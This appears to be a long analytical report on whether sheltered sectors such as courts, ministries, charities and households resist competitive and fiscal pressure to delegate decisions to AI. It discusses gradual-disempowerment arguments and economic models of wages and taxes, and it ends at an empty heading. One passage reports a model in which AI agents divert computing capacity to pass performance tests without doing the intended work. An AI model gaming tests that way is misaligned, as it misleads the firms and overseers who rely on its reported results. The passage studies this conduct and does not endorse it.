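# Sheltered and non-market sectors and the pressure to delegate to AI

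## What sheltered sectors are and why they matter for AI

A sheltered sector is a part of society where an organisation or a person can decline a cheaper or faster way of working without being driven out by a market rival. Government departments, courts, state schools, many charities and ordinary households all have some shelter. Licensed professions such as medicine and law are partly sheltered too.

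These sectors matter more now that AI systems can do much of the work behind organisations' decisions, such as sorting applications, weighing options and drafting rulings. A company that hands such decisions to AI may undercut a competitor that keeps people in charge and take its customers. A tax office does not face this competitive pressure because it has no customers to lose. It is unclear whether this will keep people in charge of its decisions, or for how long.

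In this report, delegation means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person used to make. Competitive pressure is the threat of losing customers, income or existence to rivals that delegate more.

The non-market sector is narrower than the sheltered sector and has a statistical definition. In its regulation on national accounts, the EU (2013) sorts producers by whether the government controls them and whether their output is market or non-market. A ministry is government-controlled and non-market. A state railway that charges real fares is a public corporation, because it sells on a market. A charity that gives its services away is private and non-market. Many sheltered organisations, such as law firms, do sell their services, so something other than non-market status must shelter them.

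### The argument from competition

Sheltered sectors are interesting because of a worry raised by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe involved AI systems suddenly seizing control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower path, on which AI improves in small steps and people lose control gradually. They start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. Firms need workers, and states need officials and taxpayers. People also have direct controls, such as votes and purchases. In their account, both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought, and losses in one domain speed up losses in the others until people can no longer regain their influence.

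Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would go along with this because decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who yield eventually displace those who resist.

Suppose a translation agency charges £100 for a job that costs it £95. A rival hands the translation and scheduling to AI, cuts its costs by a fifth to £76, and lowers its price to £80. The first agency can keep its price and lose its clients, or match the rival's price and lose £15 on every job. Its owner may believe firmly in human translators, but that only delays the outcome by a few months. After that, the market consists of agencies that delegate, even if nobody has changed their mind. This kind of change, in which some ways of working survive and others do not, is called selection.

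Several later works rest on the same logic. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), companies that would rather keep their employees "could be forced by competitive pressures to replace them". *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an automation arms race between rival firms that leaves both workers and owners worse off. The model depends on an externality, a cost that each firm imposes on others and so leaves out of its own calculations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, places the competition earlier than most works do, arguing that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI agents. Such teams may outperform purely human labour even where their human members have given up much of their own judgement. If so, displacement can begin well before any AI system runs a company.

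This argument depends on competition. Keeping people in charge puts an organisation at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage is fatal only if someone else can take its income. Kulveit and colleagues extend their case to states, which have their own motives for adopting AI, but the claim that organisations resisting AI will disappear is strongest in a market.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls for an estimate of how strong the selection pressure is compared with people's selfish reasons for not losing control. The notes raise this question about the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, but it applies equally to a county court. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the risk and none that slows it. Jedlička suggests that political mobilisation,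 social conflict and public attitudes could provide the missing feedback, and expects AI to spread at several speeds at once. A large group of institutions that can refuse to delegate to AI and still survive would also slow the risk, if they kept refusing.

### Cowen's prediction

In an October 2024 Bloomberg column, *AI's Effect on the US Economy Will Be Wildly Uneven*, the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen divides the economy by how easily an organisation can go out of business. Programming consultancies and media companies have no guaranteed revenue, and newcomers can enter their trades freely. Cowen (2024) expects that if the consultancies fail to keep pace with AI, "in a year or two they will be gone".

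Other institutions close slowly or never. A state university that teaches badly may lose some students and still be open decades later. Donors may not learn of a charity's failings for years, and some will already have left it money in their wills. The column predicts from this contrast that organisations in fluid and competitive sectors will face heavy pressure to adopt AI, and that those outside such sectors will not. The full prediction appears in The Star's reprint of the column, *AI's uneven effect on the US economy*.

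Cowen's examples include tenured professors and civil servants. A tenured professor who refuses to use AI in the classroom will almost certainly keep the post, so full classroom use may have to wait until a generation retires. Students, who can fail or drop out, use AI eagerly. Civil servants with protected jobs may use it to draft emails or summarise documents, but the bureaucracy as a whole faces no comparable pressure to reorganise itself around AI, because its continued existence is "more or less assured".

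Cowen still held this view in February 2025, when he wrote in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) that governmental and subsidised sectors "just won't adopt AI, or use it effectively, all that quickly". He added that slow sectors tend to become a larger share of the economy as the others grow more efficient. In a speech reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he estimated that the slow sectors make up roughly 40% to 50% of US output, counting government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits. Their slow adoption is a large part of why he expects AI to raise US growth only from 2% to 2.5% a year.

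Cowen's column supports this hypothesis with good examples but no data. He grants that shelter is "a matter of degree" and that the size of each group is debatable. He is also forecasting growth, so he treats slowness as a drawback. To anyone who fears gradual disempowerment, the same slowness looks like protection. Even then, it is not necessarily welcome, because an office that keeps people in charge may also keep its backlog and prejudices. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes the argument that AI which truly serves human aims could make better decisions than selfish and incompetent humans.

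Apart from their size, these sectors matter because they include many of the institutions through which people can influence how AI is governed, such as tax-funded courts, legislatures and regulators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a condition in which people lose the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and also lose any realistic means of getting that ability back. If people still make the decisions in courts, legislatures and regulators, they can change the rules under which the markets run.

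### Four sources of shelter

Cowen's test, how easily an organisation can go under, lumps together protections that work in different ways and fail in different ways.

Tax funding is the most familiar form of shelter from competition. A town council, for example, funds its planning office from taxes. If the office takes ten weeks to decide an application that software could decide in a minute, the applicant can complain but can't take the application to a competing office. The office is still exposed to the council, which can cut its funding at any time.

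The law can also limit who may do the work, which protects the profession as a whole far more than any one member. In most countries only people with a particular licence may prescribe morphine, so a software company cannot set up as a cheaper prescriber. But the licence does not protect a clinic from a licensed competitor that sees twice as many patients by letting AI handle triage and follow-up.

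Some other organisations have no owners to claim the profits. Under the US tax authority's *Exemption Requirements*, a charity with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) may not pass any of its earnings to a private shareholder. A counselling charity of this kind therefore has no investors who would profit from replacing its counsellors with a chatbot, and no shareholders who could sell it to someone less scrupulous. But it still needs donors, who can compare it with other charities.

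Finally, some activities involve no sale at all. When parents decide how to look after a sick child, nobody pays them for the decision and no other household can compete to make it. No activity is better sheltered from displacement, but parents can still ask a chatbot and do whatever it recommends.

Most institutions combine these protections unevenly. A state school has tax funding, usually employs qualified teachers and has no owners. A nonprofit hospital has no owners and a licensed staff, but it sells treatment and can lose patients to a nearby hospital. Two colleges may both count as higher education while one depends on an endowment and the other on next autumn's fees. The important factor in each case is slack, meaning how much extra cost the organisation can bear to keep people in charge, and for how many years. The name of the sector is at best a rough guide to slack. A person can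 also be sheltered when their employer is not, as with a tenured professor at a college close to bankruptcy.

### Aid, delegation and staff cuts

Writers on AI and work often fail to distinguish between using AI as an aid, delegating decisions to it, and cutting staff because of it. Suppose an office that decides housing benefit claims buys an AI system. In the first year, officers use it as an aid, having it summarise claimants' letters before they weigh each claim themselves. In the second year, the system also recommends an outcome and gives its reasons, and each officer signs off two hundred claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves just under two and a half minutes for each. The office has now delegated most of its decisions to the system, although officers still sign them and nobody has lost a job.

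Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, describes in *Behavioural feasible set* how decision support begins to work as "delegated judgement" once a system routinely gives managers proposals that fit their limited time and come with plausible reasons. Park borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can hold real authority while the manager keeps formal authority. The vendor then holds part of that real authority, because its training of the model limits what the model will recommend.

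*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, offers a usable test of whether human approval has substance. It does only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. An officer with two and a half minutes per claim would struggle to meet these conditions.

Staff cuts can accompany aid, delegation, or neither. The benefit office could dismiss its clerical staff once software summarises the post, and leave every decision with the officers. Or it could hand over all its decisions and keep everyone, perhaps because the law makes dismissal hard. Evidence of one change therefore doesn't establish another. If most officials in a survey report using AI, they may be using it only as an aid, and a fall in headcount doesn't show whether people or software make the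 decisions. The shelter hypothesis in its original form is similarly imprecise, since Cowen wrote about pressure to adopt AI. A ministry could adopt AI quickly but rarely delegate decisions to it, or adoption could lead to delegation within a year.

### How a refuge could fail

A sheltered sector could fail to protect human decisions because pressure to delegate to AI reaches it indirectly. A finance ministry may notice that private insurers settle claims at a fraction of the old cost, and set a benefit office's budget as if it could do the same. Or claimants may use AI to write more and longer appeals than the officers can read. In both cases the pressure is a spillover from elsewhere, and the office has lost nothing to a rival.

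The sector could also fail without any pressure, because people inside it choose to delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes institutions handing over consequential decisions because AI systems seem more capable, efficient or reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds a motive that has little to do with results, the assumption in many institutions that replacing labour with technology is modern in itself, which makes anyone who objects look sentimental.

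Cowen's civil servant, who uses AI to lighten the day's work, fits this second pattern fairly well. Job protection removes the fear that would force an official to use AI, but not the wish to go home earlier. Officials with enough slack to refuse the system's recommendation can also approve it unread. If the recommendation is wrong, a benefit office won't lose customers or close, whereas a company that delegates badly can lose business to one that delegates well.

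The two kinds of failure should produce different patterns of delegation. If outside pressure is reaching sheltered bodies, delegation there should lag behind the market and jump when budgets tighten or requests pile up. If people are delegating by choice, it should rise even without that pressure, including in households, where no budget officer imposes it.

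## What theory says about delegating without competition

A sheltered organisation can refuse a cheaper method and survive, but the people inside it may still want the money or time the method would save. Economists have studied such organisations since at least the 1930s, mostly to explain why they waste money. Their explanations were not about AI, but they have different implications for whether a sheltered organisation will delegate to it.

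### The quiet life and other classic accounts

The British economist John Hicks argued in 1935 that monopolists often use part of their advantage to have a quiet life. Maximizing profit takes effort and worry, and an owner without competitors can settle for much less profit. Such an owner may know of a cheaper method but not adopt it, because that would mean retraining staff and arguing with suppliers. Hicks offered this as a conjecture, and economists tested it only decades later.

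Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, doubted that every firm already used its workers and machines as well as it could. Economists had assumed this when they estimated how much monopolies and tariffs cost a country by distorting prices and quantities, and had usually found losses well under 1% of national income. The gap between what an organisation produces and what it could produce with the same staff and equipment is called X-inefficiency.

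Two Egyptian oil refineries stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years labour productivity in one was nearly double that in the other. The less productive refinery began to catch up only when new managers took over the same workforce. Advisers from the International Labour Organization reorganised factories in several countries and often cut unit costs by more than 25% without new capital. When advisers revisited some plants in India and Pakistan a year or more later, the managers had gone back to the old methods.

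Leibenstein's explanation is that effort is burdensome and employment contracts leave much of it unspecified. Where competitive pressure is light, many people therefore accept higher costs in return for an easier day and better relations with their colleagues.

Leibenstein admitted that this evidence has limits. The cases may be unrepresentative, and he could find little data on innovations that firms had skipped for lack of pressure. Some of the slow adoption also occurred in ordinary industries. Electric locomotives offered American copper mines a cost saving of 67% from the mid-1920s, yet by 1940 fewer than a third of the mines' locomotives were electric. But a British study that Leibenstein cites attributed just over 40% of innovations to direct competition or the example of other firms. Apparently more than half had some other origin, so firms do adopt new methods without pressure from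 rivals.

The article was very controversial, and Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, places the Chicago economist George Stigler at the forefront of its critics. Stigler objected in 1976 that managers who take life easier are getting something they value, and that this is called waste only because economists have a different goal in mind.

Leibenstein and Stigler agree that people protected from competition use some of their freedom to make their lives easier. In many of Leibenstein's cases, managers had to work harder to introduce the cheaper method, whereas an AI system that drafts decisions saves effort for the official who uses it. If the quiet-life argument is right, a tax inspector will happily let software write the assessment, but the head of the tax office will put off rebuilding the office around that software, since this would mean a fight with the staff. Inspectors could therefore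 hand over most of their real decisions years before the staffing figures change.

Unlike Hicks's monopolist, tax-funded bodies may have someone else to pay when they overspend. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied this problem in the socialist economies of Hungary, Yugoslavia and China. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) wrote that an organisation's budget constraint softens when its spending no longer has to match its earnings, because another institution, typically the state, will cover the excess. The constraint becomes softer as rescue seems more likely. In a later essay with the same title, Kornai (2014) added that the problem develops once people come to expect rescue, and that a single bailout does not create it.

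Suppose a hospital is on course to overspend by £10 million a year and could save the whole sum by letting AI decide which patients to treat first. Its managers think there is a 90% chance that the health ministry will cover any overspending, so the saving is worth only £1 million to the hospital on average. If the change costs £2 million in disruption, the managers will not make it, though they would if the hospital had to cover its own overspending.

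A soft budget also gives managers less reason to limit spending. Kornai argues that it makes organisations less responsive to prices and can generate excess demand. Managers with such a budget might well buy an AI system that saves nothing and keep all their staff. But many public bodies face financial pressure even though they have no market rivals. For a town council that is not allowed to run a deficit, a saving of £10 million is worth the full £10 million, and is more urgent if wages are rising.

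Nonprofits may be short of money too. The American legal scholar Henry Hansmann based his 1980 theory of nonprofits on the rule that they can't pay out their profits. Donors and customers often can't judge what they are paying for, as when someone in London pays for food parcels in Sudan. The owner of a for-profit relief company could send fewer parcels and keep the difference. A nonprofit has no owner who gains by skimping, so people have more reason to trust it.

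The same restriction weakens the motive to cut costs, and Hansmann accepted that nonprofits would probably be less efficient as a result. But they can still spend any savings on their mission. If a chatbot would let a counselling charity help twice as many callers, its director has a reason other than profit to adopt it, and a long waiting list could make that reason strong.

### How much of the incentive shelter removes

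Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models people who use AI as a substitute for their own reasoning. One formula in the model makes it possible to separate competitive pressure from the other reasons to delegate:

u = y − χ·max(0, ȳ − y)

Here u is a person's payoff, y is that person's output and ȳ is the average output. χ (chi) is the penalty for each unit by which the person's output falls below the average, for example through lower wages or a poor ranking. Meng wrote the formula for individuals, so applying it to offices or sectors, with χ = 0 for a sheltered one, is only an illustration.

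An office might produce 100 units when people run it and 120, the average elsewhere, if it delegates. If χ is 2, the office gets 100 − 2 × 20 = 60 by keeping people in charge and 120 by delegating, so delegating is worth 60. If χ is zero, it gets 100 by keeping people in charge, so delegating is worth 20. Shelter removes two-thirds of the incentive, but whoever runs the office will still delegate unless they value human control at more than 20.

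With these numbers, shelter from competition changes the outcome only for offices that value human control at between 20 and 60. An office that values it at 10 delegates either way, while one that values it at 30 delegates only if it is exposed to competition.

The exposed office's choice also depends on what the other offices do. If they all still relied on people, the average would be 100 and refusing would bring no penalty, so the office that values human control at 30 would refuse. Once the others have delegated, the same office delegates too. A whole market of such offices could therefore end up delegating even though they would all have preferred that nobody did. Meng calls this an arms-race externality, because each person's use of AI raises the average that the others have to match. A sheltered office with χ = 0 makes the same choice whatever the others do.

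In Meng's full model, people adopt AI even without a penalty. They weigh more output now against weaker skills later, and the equations for each person's choice are the same as if χ were zero. This result comes partly from assuming that the first bit of AI use has an unlimited marginal return, which guarantees some adoption, and that nobody values human control for its own sake. The model is therefore better evidence that adoption can happen without competition than that sheltered institutions will adopt AI whatever their values.

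Delegation can also grow without outside pressure. People in the model estimate the risk of AI failure from experience, and every quiet period lowers their estimate by a fixed fraction. Someone who starts at 30% and lowers the estimate by a tenth after each quiet year will put the risk at about 10% after ten such years. As their estimates fall, people rely on AI more, provided its quality does not fall too fast. Meanwhile the true risk rises, because unchecked work accumulates and skills fade. Meng acknowledges that people who understood this process would not necessarily grow complacent.

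Meng finds that after a failure, people may use more AI rather than go back to doing the work themselves if they have to meet an output target and have already lost some of their skill. In the model, the labour market sets the target. But a ministry can create a similar target without any market by requiring its benefit office to decide a fixed number of claims every week.

### Lock-in inside a sheltered office

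People can also get stuck in a habit of delegating. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) describes strategies for using AI that run from scrutinising everything it produces to accepting its output by default. People change strategy according to how far they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Those who care mainly about volume tend to settle on accepting by default. They check little, so they are slow to find mistakes that would reduce their trust. Hila calls this throughput lock-in, and it can happen even to someone with no competitors or colleagues.

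Lock-in across a group does depend on other people. Hila models it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does so. Suppose two caseworkers in a ministry want the same promotion, which will go to whoever closes more files. With invented scores, each gets 3 if both check the AI's recommendations, and 2 if both approve them unread and the errors come back to the office. If only one checks, that caseworker gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each scores higher by not checking, whatever the other does, so both stop checking and get 2 instead of 3.

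According to Hila, careful users give in because refusing puts them at a disadvantage once most others have delegated. That disadvantage can arise without a market. The ministry has no competitor, but its promotion rules make its staff compete with each other. It can also change those rules. Hila argues that audits, disclosure requirements and penalties can make careful use the better choice, and a body with slack can accept the slower work that follows. The model describes possible outcomes but includes no data on how common they are.

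Competition may also restrain AI systems after firms have delegated to them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the intended work. Each agent's objective includes both its score on that task and the firm's profit. As agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes each further unit of useful AI work more profitable. This gives the agents a reason to divert less. The restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss.

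Pinter's model concerns firms that sell in markets. A benefit office has no profit to include in an AI agent's objective, so it would presumably have to rely more on audits and rules. If so, delegation could be rarer in sheltered bodies but harder to control where it happens.

### Reasons to delegate that need no market

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists three incentives for states to adopt AI: rivalry with other states, administrative efficiency and tighter control. None of them requires customers or prices.

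A country that keeps people in charge of its defence, economic planning or diplomacy may lose ground to one that gives AI more power. This is competitive pressure in the full sense, since a state can lose a war, but within government it ranges from strong for an air-defence command to very weak for a court that handles wills.

Efficiency matters in both places. AI systems can work overnight, process more information than officials can and apply a policy more consistently. They may also cost less in the long run, even if they are expensive to set up. The motive for delegating need not be cynical, since a minister may hand over planning decisions simply to spare people a ten-week wait.

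Delegating to gain control is more troubling. Officials can take bribes, build up their own power or challenge an order that offends their conscience. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems would do none of this if their operators controlled them successfully, which makes them attractive to governments that put stability and control first. But officials' discretion also protects citizens, because officials can use judgement when they apply the law, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. A ruler who wants to remove that discretion places a negative value on human control, and in the worked example would delegate even if output stayed at 100.

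Kulveit and colleagues argue here from incentives but do not estimate how strong each one is. They also treat the state largely as a single actor, although the people who run it have their own motives.

One of these is winning elections. A health minister who has promised shorter waiting lists may have three years to deliver them. Faster decisions will show within that time, but a gradual loss of skill among officials probably won't. In Meng's model, people who give less weight to the future delegate more, and a minister facing an election has good reason to think short-term. Voters might discourage delegation if they dislike AI deciding their cases, but they could easily miss a system that only recommends decisions for officials to sign.

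Career incentives can also encourage managers to adopt AI. A hospital director can describe a new AI triage system at conferences and in job applications, but has nothing new to announce if experienced nurses stay at the front desk. Because managers gain more prestige from launching a system than from saving money, they could add AI while keeping the existing staff, and the AI could gradually take over the staff's decisions. A soft budget would let the organization pay for both.

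### Who decides whether to refuse

An organisation with enough slack to ignore a cheaper method can also refuse one on principle. For example, a court with secure funding can keep paying judges to hear cases in person if the people in charge value human judgement more than the time and money that delegation would save.

But such values belong to the people in an organisation rather than to the organisation itself, and those people often disagree. Suppose again that delegation would bring a benefit office a gain of 20. The claimants together value having a person decide their cases at 30, but they have no say. The director values it at only 5 and will get the credit for a shorter queue. Slack leaves the office free to keep human control, but the director makes the choice and delegates, even though human control is worth more to the claimants than the gain.

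The caseworkers have less formal power than the director but more influence over what happens to each file. How they use that influence depends largely on whether they enjoy deciding. A judge who sees deciding cases as the whole point of the job will probably want to keep doing it, while an official with four hundred nearly identical parking appeals may be glad to stop deciding them.

On this reasoning, shelter from competition best protects human decisions where the person whose judgement AI would replace also controls whether to use it and wants to keep deciding. Senior judges and tenured professors come fairly close to this, as do parents, although a parent with a sick child may badly want someone else to decide. The protection is weakest in large offices that handle routine cases, where managers can delegate their staff's decisions to AI and the staff have little reason to object as long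 as they keep their jobs.

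## How wages, taxes and comparison carry pressure across sectors

In the previous section's example, a sheltered office gained 20 by delegating, whatever other offices did. In practice, the gain depends partly on staff costs, and a public office hires from the same labour market as the firms around it. It also spends taxes that those firms and their workers pay, and the people who set its budget can see what similar work costs elsewhere. Automation in the market sector can therefore change an office's incentives even if the office has no competitors.

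### Baumol's cost disease

The classic account of how pressure spreads across sectors concerns wages. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into activities where output per hour of work rises steadily and activities where it rises only occasionally. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting them. In teaching or live music, the labour is itself what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour across its five players, and the audience would object to a performance with fewer players.

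Suppose that output per hour grows at a rate r in the first group and not at all in the second, while wages in both grow at r. After t years, one unit of output costs:

first group: W·e^(rt) / (b·e^(rt)) = W/b

second group: W·e^(rt) / a

Here W is the starting wage, and b and a are the two groups' starting outputs per hour. Growth cancels out of the first cost but stays in the second. With growth of 2% a year, a school lesson or a court hearing costs twice as much after 35 years, even though teachers and judges work as well as before. Economists call this rise in cost the cost disease.

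This can happen even when wages differ between sectors. Baumol assumed only that wages could not drift apart forever, because workers would eventually leave the worse-paid jobs. Some services then shrink and become luxuries, and others are left to amateurs. Hospitals, private colleges and other nonprofits survive if donations keep up with their costs. Tax-funded services need a larger budget every year to maintain the same level of service.

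The article was about American cities. Reforming mayors took office expecting to free up money by ending waste and corruption, and were baffled when the deficit remained. They also could not raise taxes indefinitely, because each city competes with other cities and with its own suburbs for firms and taxpayers. This competition limits the funding for a city's planning office, even though the office itself may have no rivals.

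Baumol saw no cure for rising costs in these services, because the technology limited how far anyone could reduce the labour. AI makes that limit doubtful for some of them. A family waiting for a decision on housing benefit cares whether the decision is right and perhaps who made it, but hardly how many hours of work it took. If software can make such decisions, the extra cost of using staff becomes the price of keeping people in charge, and it goes up every year that wages rise elsewhere.

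### The price of refusing to automate

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, add AI to an economy with two sectors. One sells goods and services on a competitive market. The other provides tax-funded services such as healthcare and education. Production in both consists of many tasks. Capital, meaning machines and software, can do a share I of them, and only people can do the rest. Progress in AI raises I. One unit of output costs:

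P = (R/A)^I · W^(1−I)

A task done by capital costs R/A, the rent on the equipment divided by its productivity. The same task done by a person costs W. P is therefore a geometric average of the two costs, weighted by the share of tasks each does. The average is geometric because the model assumes that every task takes the same share of spending, so producers use more of a task when it becomes cheaper. Workers can move between the sectors, so both sectors pay the same W.

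When market firms automate more tasks, their costs fall below their prices. The firms try to expand and bid against each other for workers until higher wages bring costs back up to prices. Public services have to pay the new wage too, whether or not they have automated anything.

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that a task costs £100 when a person does it and £80 when capital does it. Market firms raise the share of tasks they automate from 40% to 70%. Public services start at 25% and can either stay there or rise by the same 30 points, to 55%.

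Before the change, a unit of market output costs 80^0.4 × 100^0.6 = £91.46. Competition brings the cost back to that figure afterwards, so the new wage must satisfy 80^0.7 × W^0.3 = 91.46. This gives W = £125, a rise of 25%. Putting the old and new wages into the formula for public services gives the other costs.

| | Tasks done by capital | Cost of a task done by a person | Cost of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
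| Market, before | 40% | £100 | £91.46 |
| Market, after | 70% | £125 | £91.46 |
| Public services, before | 25% | £100 | £94.57 |
| Public services, after, if they refuse | 25% | £125 | £111.80 |
| Public services, after, if they automate | 55% | £125 | £97.79 |

Public services become about 18% more expensive if they refuse to automate and about 3% more expensive if they automate. Costs rise even with automation because people still do a larger share of the tasks in public services than in the market sector.

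Automation in the market sector raises wages, which also makes it more expensive for public services to refuse to automate. At the old wage, automating those 30 points would have cut the cost of a public service from £94.57 to £88.45, a saving of about £6. At the new wage, it saves about £14. The software costs the same as before, but the person it replaces costs £125 instead of £100, so each automated task saves 36% instead of 20%. Managers who value human work at £10 per unit would have refused at the old wage but will automate at the new one, even though their values have not changed and nobody has threatened to take their work.

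Bastani and colleagues take the share of automated tasks as given, so their model shows the cost of refusing to automate but doesn't predict who will bear it. Automating a task also doesn't necessarily mean delegating a decision. In a benefit office, costs create pressure to automate officers' judgements only when little else remains to automate or when the officers' time is the main expense.

Using AI as an aid could relieve some of this pressure. In the model, public services become cheaper if AI helps teachers prepare lessons or doctors reach a diagnosis without replacing them. A similar gain in the private sector makes public services more expensive, because it raises the wages they have to match.

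### When wages fall instead

Market automation raises public costs by this route only if wages rise. In the model, wages rise because firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price. Bastani and colleagues also work out the case in which the amount of capital can't grow.

They calibrate the model to the 27 countries of the EU, where by their measure capital already does about 54% of market tasks and 22% of public-service tasks. Their main scenario raises the market share by 5 percentage points and the public-service share by 2.5. Wages rise by 2.8% if capital is unlimited but fall by 9% to 10% if the stock of capital is fixed, because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks while firms compete for scarce machines. The saving from automating a task shrinks from 20% to 3% or 4%.

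Public services then become cheaper without automating, and their managers have little to gain by replacing staff. Bastani and colleagues suggest treating the fixed capital stock as the short run and unlimited capital as the long run, though they don't model the path between the two. If they are right, pressure through wages could be absent in the first years of rapid automation and arrive later, once firms have built enough computing capacity. The 30-point jump in the illustration could not happen with a fixed stock, because capital would become more expensive than the people it was meant to replace.

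### Whether public pay follows

Governments can also resist a rise in wages for a while. Bastani and colleagues note that a state may have power over pay in occupations where it is the main employer, and that the cost of public services would then rise less than their model implies. How closely public pay follows the market is therefore an empirical question. The link is unusually explicit in the Nordic countries.

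*Inflation in the Open Economy* (Aukrust, 1975) described a model that Norwegian economists had used since 1966 to prepare for wage negotiations. The model divides industries into exposed ones, such as shipping and most manufacturing, and sheltered ones, such as construction and most services. "Sheltered" here means sheltered only from foreign competition, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this report, so a sheltered Norwegian builder can still lose work to other local builders.

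Exposed firms have to accept world prices, so the wages they can pay depend on those prices and their own productivity. Their wages tend towards a level that leaves normal profits. Union policy and competition for workers lead sheltered industries to match those wages, and they pass the cost on in their prices. Between 1957 and 1969, output per worker grew by about 7% a year in Norway's exposed industries and 2.5% in its sheltered ones, so sheltered prices had to rise faster. Aukrust called the resulting path of wages the main course, and thought actual wages could move somewhat above or below it before profits, unions or the government brought them back.

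A ministry has no prices to raise, so taxpayers pay for its higher wages. *Pattern bargaining as a means to coordinate wages in the Nordic countries* (Calmfors, 2024) describes how pay rises spread to the public sector. Manufacturing employers and unions sign the first agreement of each bargaining round, which sets a norm that the public sector follows in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Denmark also has an automatic correction. If public pay has risen by less than private pay, public employees later receive 80% of the difference, and if it has risen by more, they lose all of the excess. With rises of 5% in the private sector and 3% in the public sector, public employees would get a further 1.6 percentage points. In Finland, however, public-sector unions reject the norm, and after a conflict the municipal unions won increases above the general level for 2023 to 2027.

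The evidence on which sector leads in wage growth is mixed. Calmfors cites two 2020 studies that found that wages in public services follow those in manufacturing. But *A small linear model of wage- and price-inflation in the norwegian economy* (Nymoen, 1991) found that wages in Norway's exposed sector also respond strongly to wages outside it, which the original model rules out. If the influence runs both ways, parallel wage rises don't prove that the exposed sector started them.

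AI could also break the wage norm. According to Calmfors (2025), in *The Nordic model of wage coordination at a crossroads*, one of the norm's main purposes is to keep labour's share of income constant. That share falls in the main EU scenario of Bastani and colleagues, whose figures imply that output per worker in the market sector grows by about 15% and wages by only 2.8%. Unions that insisted on a constant share would demand a rise of about 15%, and public employees would be entitled to the same. Firms in the model couldn't pay that much without making losses. Negotiators would have to accept a smaller share for labour or put jobs at risk, and the cost of public services would depend heavily on their choice.

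### The shift from taxed wages to lightly taxed capital

Automation also affects the revenue that pays for public services. Across the EU, governments tax labour income at about 37% and capital income at about 20%. When a machine takes over a person's task, the income from that task is taxed at the lower rate, so revenue still grows, but more slowly than the economy.

In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, output grows by 12%, labour income by 2.8% and capital income by 23%. If public services grow with demand, the deficit before interest payments rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added, a measure close to GDP. That is about two-thirds of the increase in age-related spending that the European Commission projects for 2022 to 2070.

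Lost tax revenue explains almost all of it. Automation shifts about 4.5% of value added from labour to capital, and the difference between the two tax rates is 17.4 points, which gives 0.79 points. The cost disease contributes less than 0.1 point, because public services become only 1.5% more expensive and make up about 18% of the economy. The wage effect is much larger in the illustration above, where automation advances six times as far in the market, but when automation is more modest, the tax system seems more likely to cause trouble. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1972), a one-page comment on Baumol, had already noted that a city's finances deteriorate if its tax revenue grows more slowly than income.

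The result also depends on what people expect from the state. If public services stay at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. But private consumption then grows by 17% while the number of school places and hospital treatments stays the same, and voters may not accept that for long. Governments could expand services by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but demand in the model grows by 11.3%. The gap of four points is roughly the size of the squeeze.

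Automating public services helps reduce the deficit if the level of services is fixed, but makes it slightly worse if services grow with demand. In the second case, the deficit rises by 0.83 points with no public-sector automation and by 0.92 points with as much automation as in the market sector. This happens because all the extra income goes to capital, which governments tax lightly, while the larger economy increases demand for services. Bastani and colleagues find this effect in every EU country except the Netherlands and Luxembourg when they compare no public automation with the main scenario's 2.5 points.

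A hospital or council that automates keeps most of the savings, if its funder allows it, while the resulting loss of tax revenue is spread over the whole national budget. Each body can therefore have a good financial reason to automate, even where automation by all of them would not reduce the deficit.

Other parts of the budget could absorb the pressure first. Pensions and other cash benefits amount to 17.6% of EU value added. If governments raise them only in line with prices or wages, that share falls by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, more than enough to cover the gap. Pensioners would then bear the cost, and the benefit office could keep its staff.

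If foreign investors finance all the new capital and pay tax on it in their own countries, the deficit instead rises by 2.9 points, whether or not services grow. This could matter for Europe if companies outside it own the AI systems. The model also assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work, but job losses would reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits. With a fixed capital stock, the effects shrink by roughly half or more. The deficit then rises by 0.47 points if services follow demand and falls by 0.34 if they don't.

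### Payment by comparison

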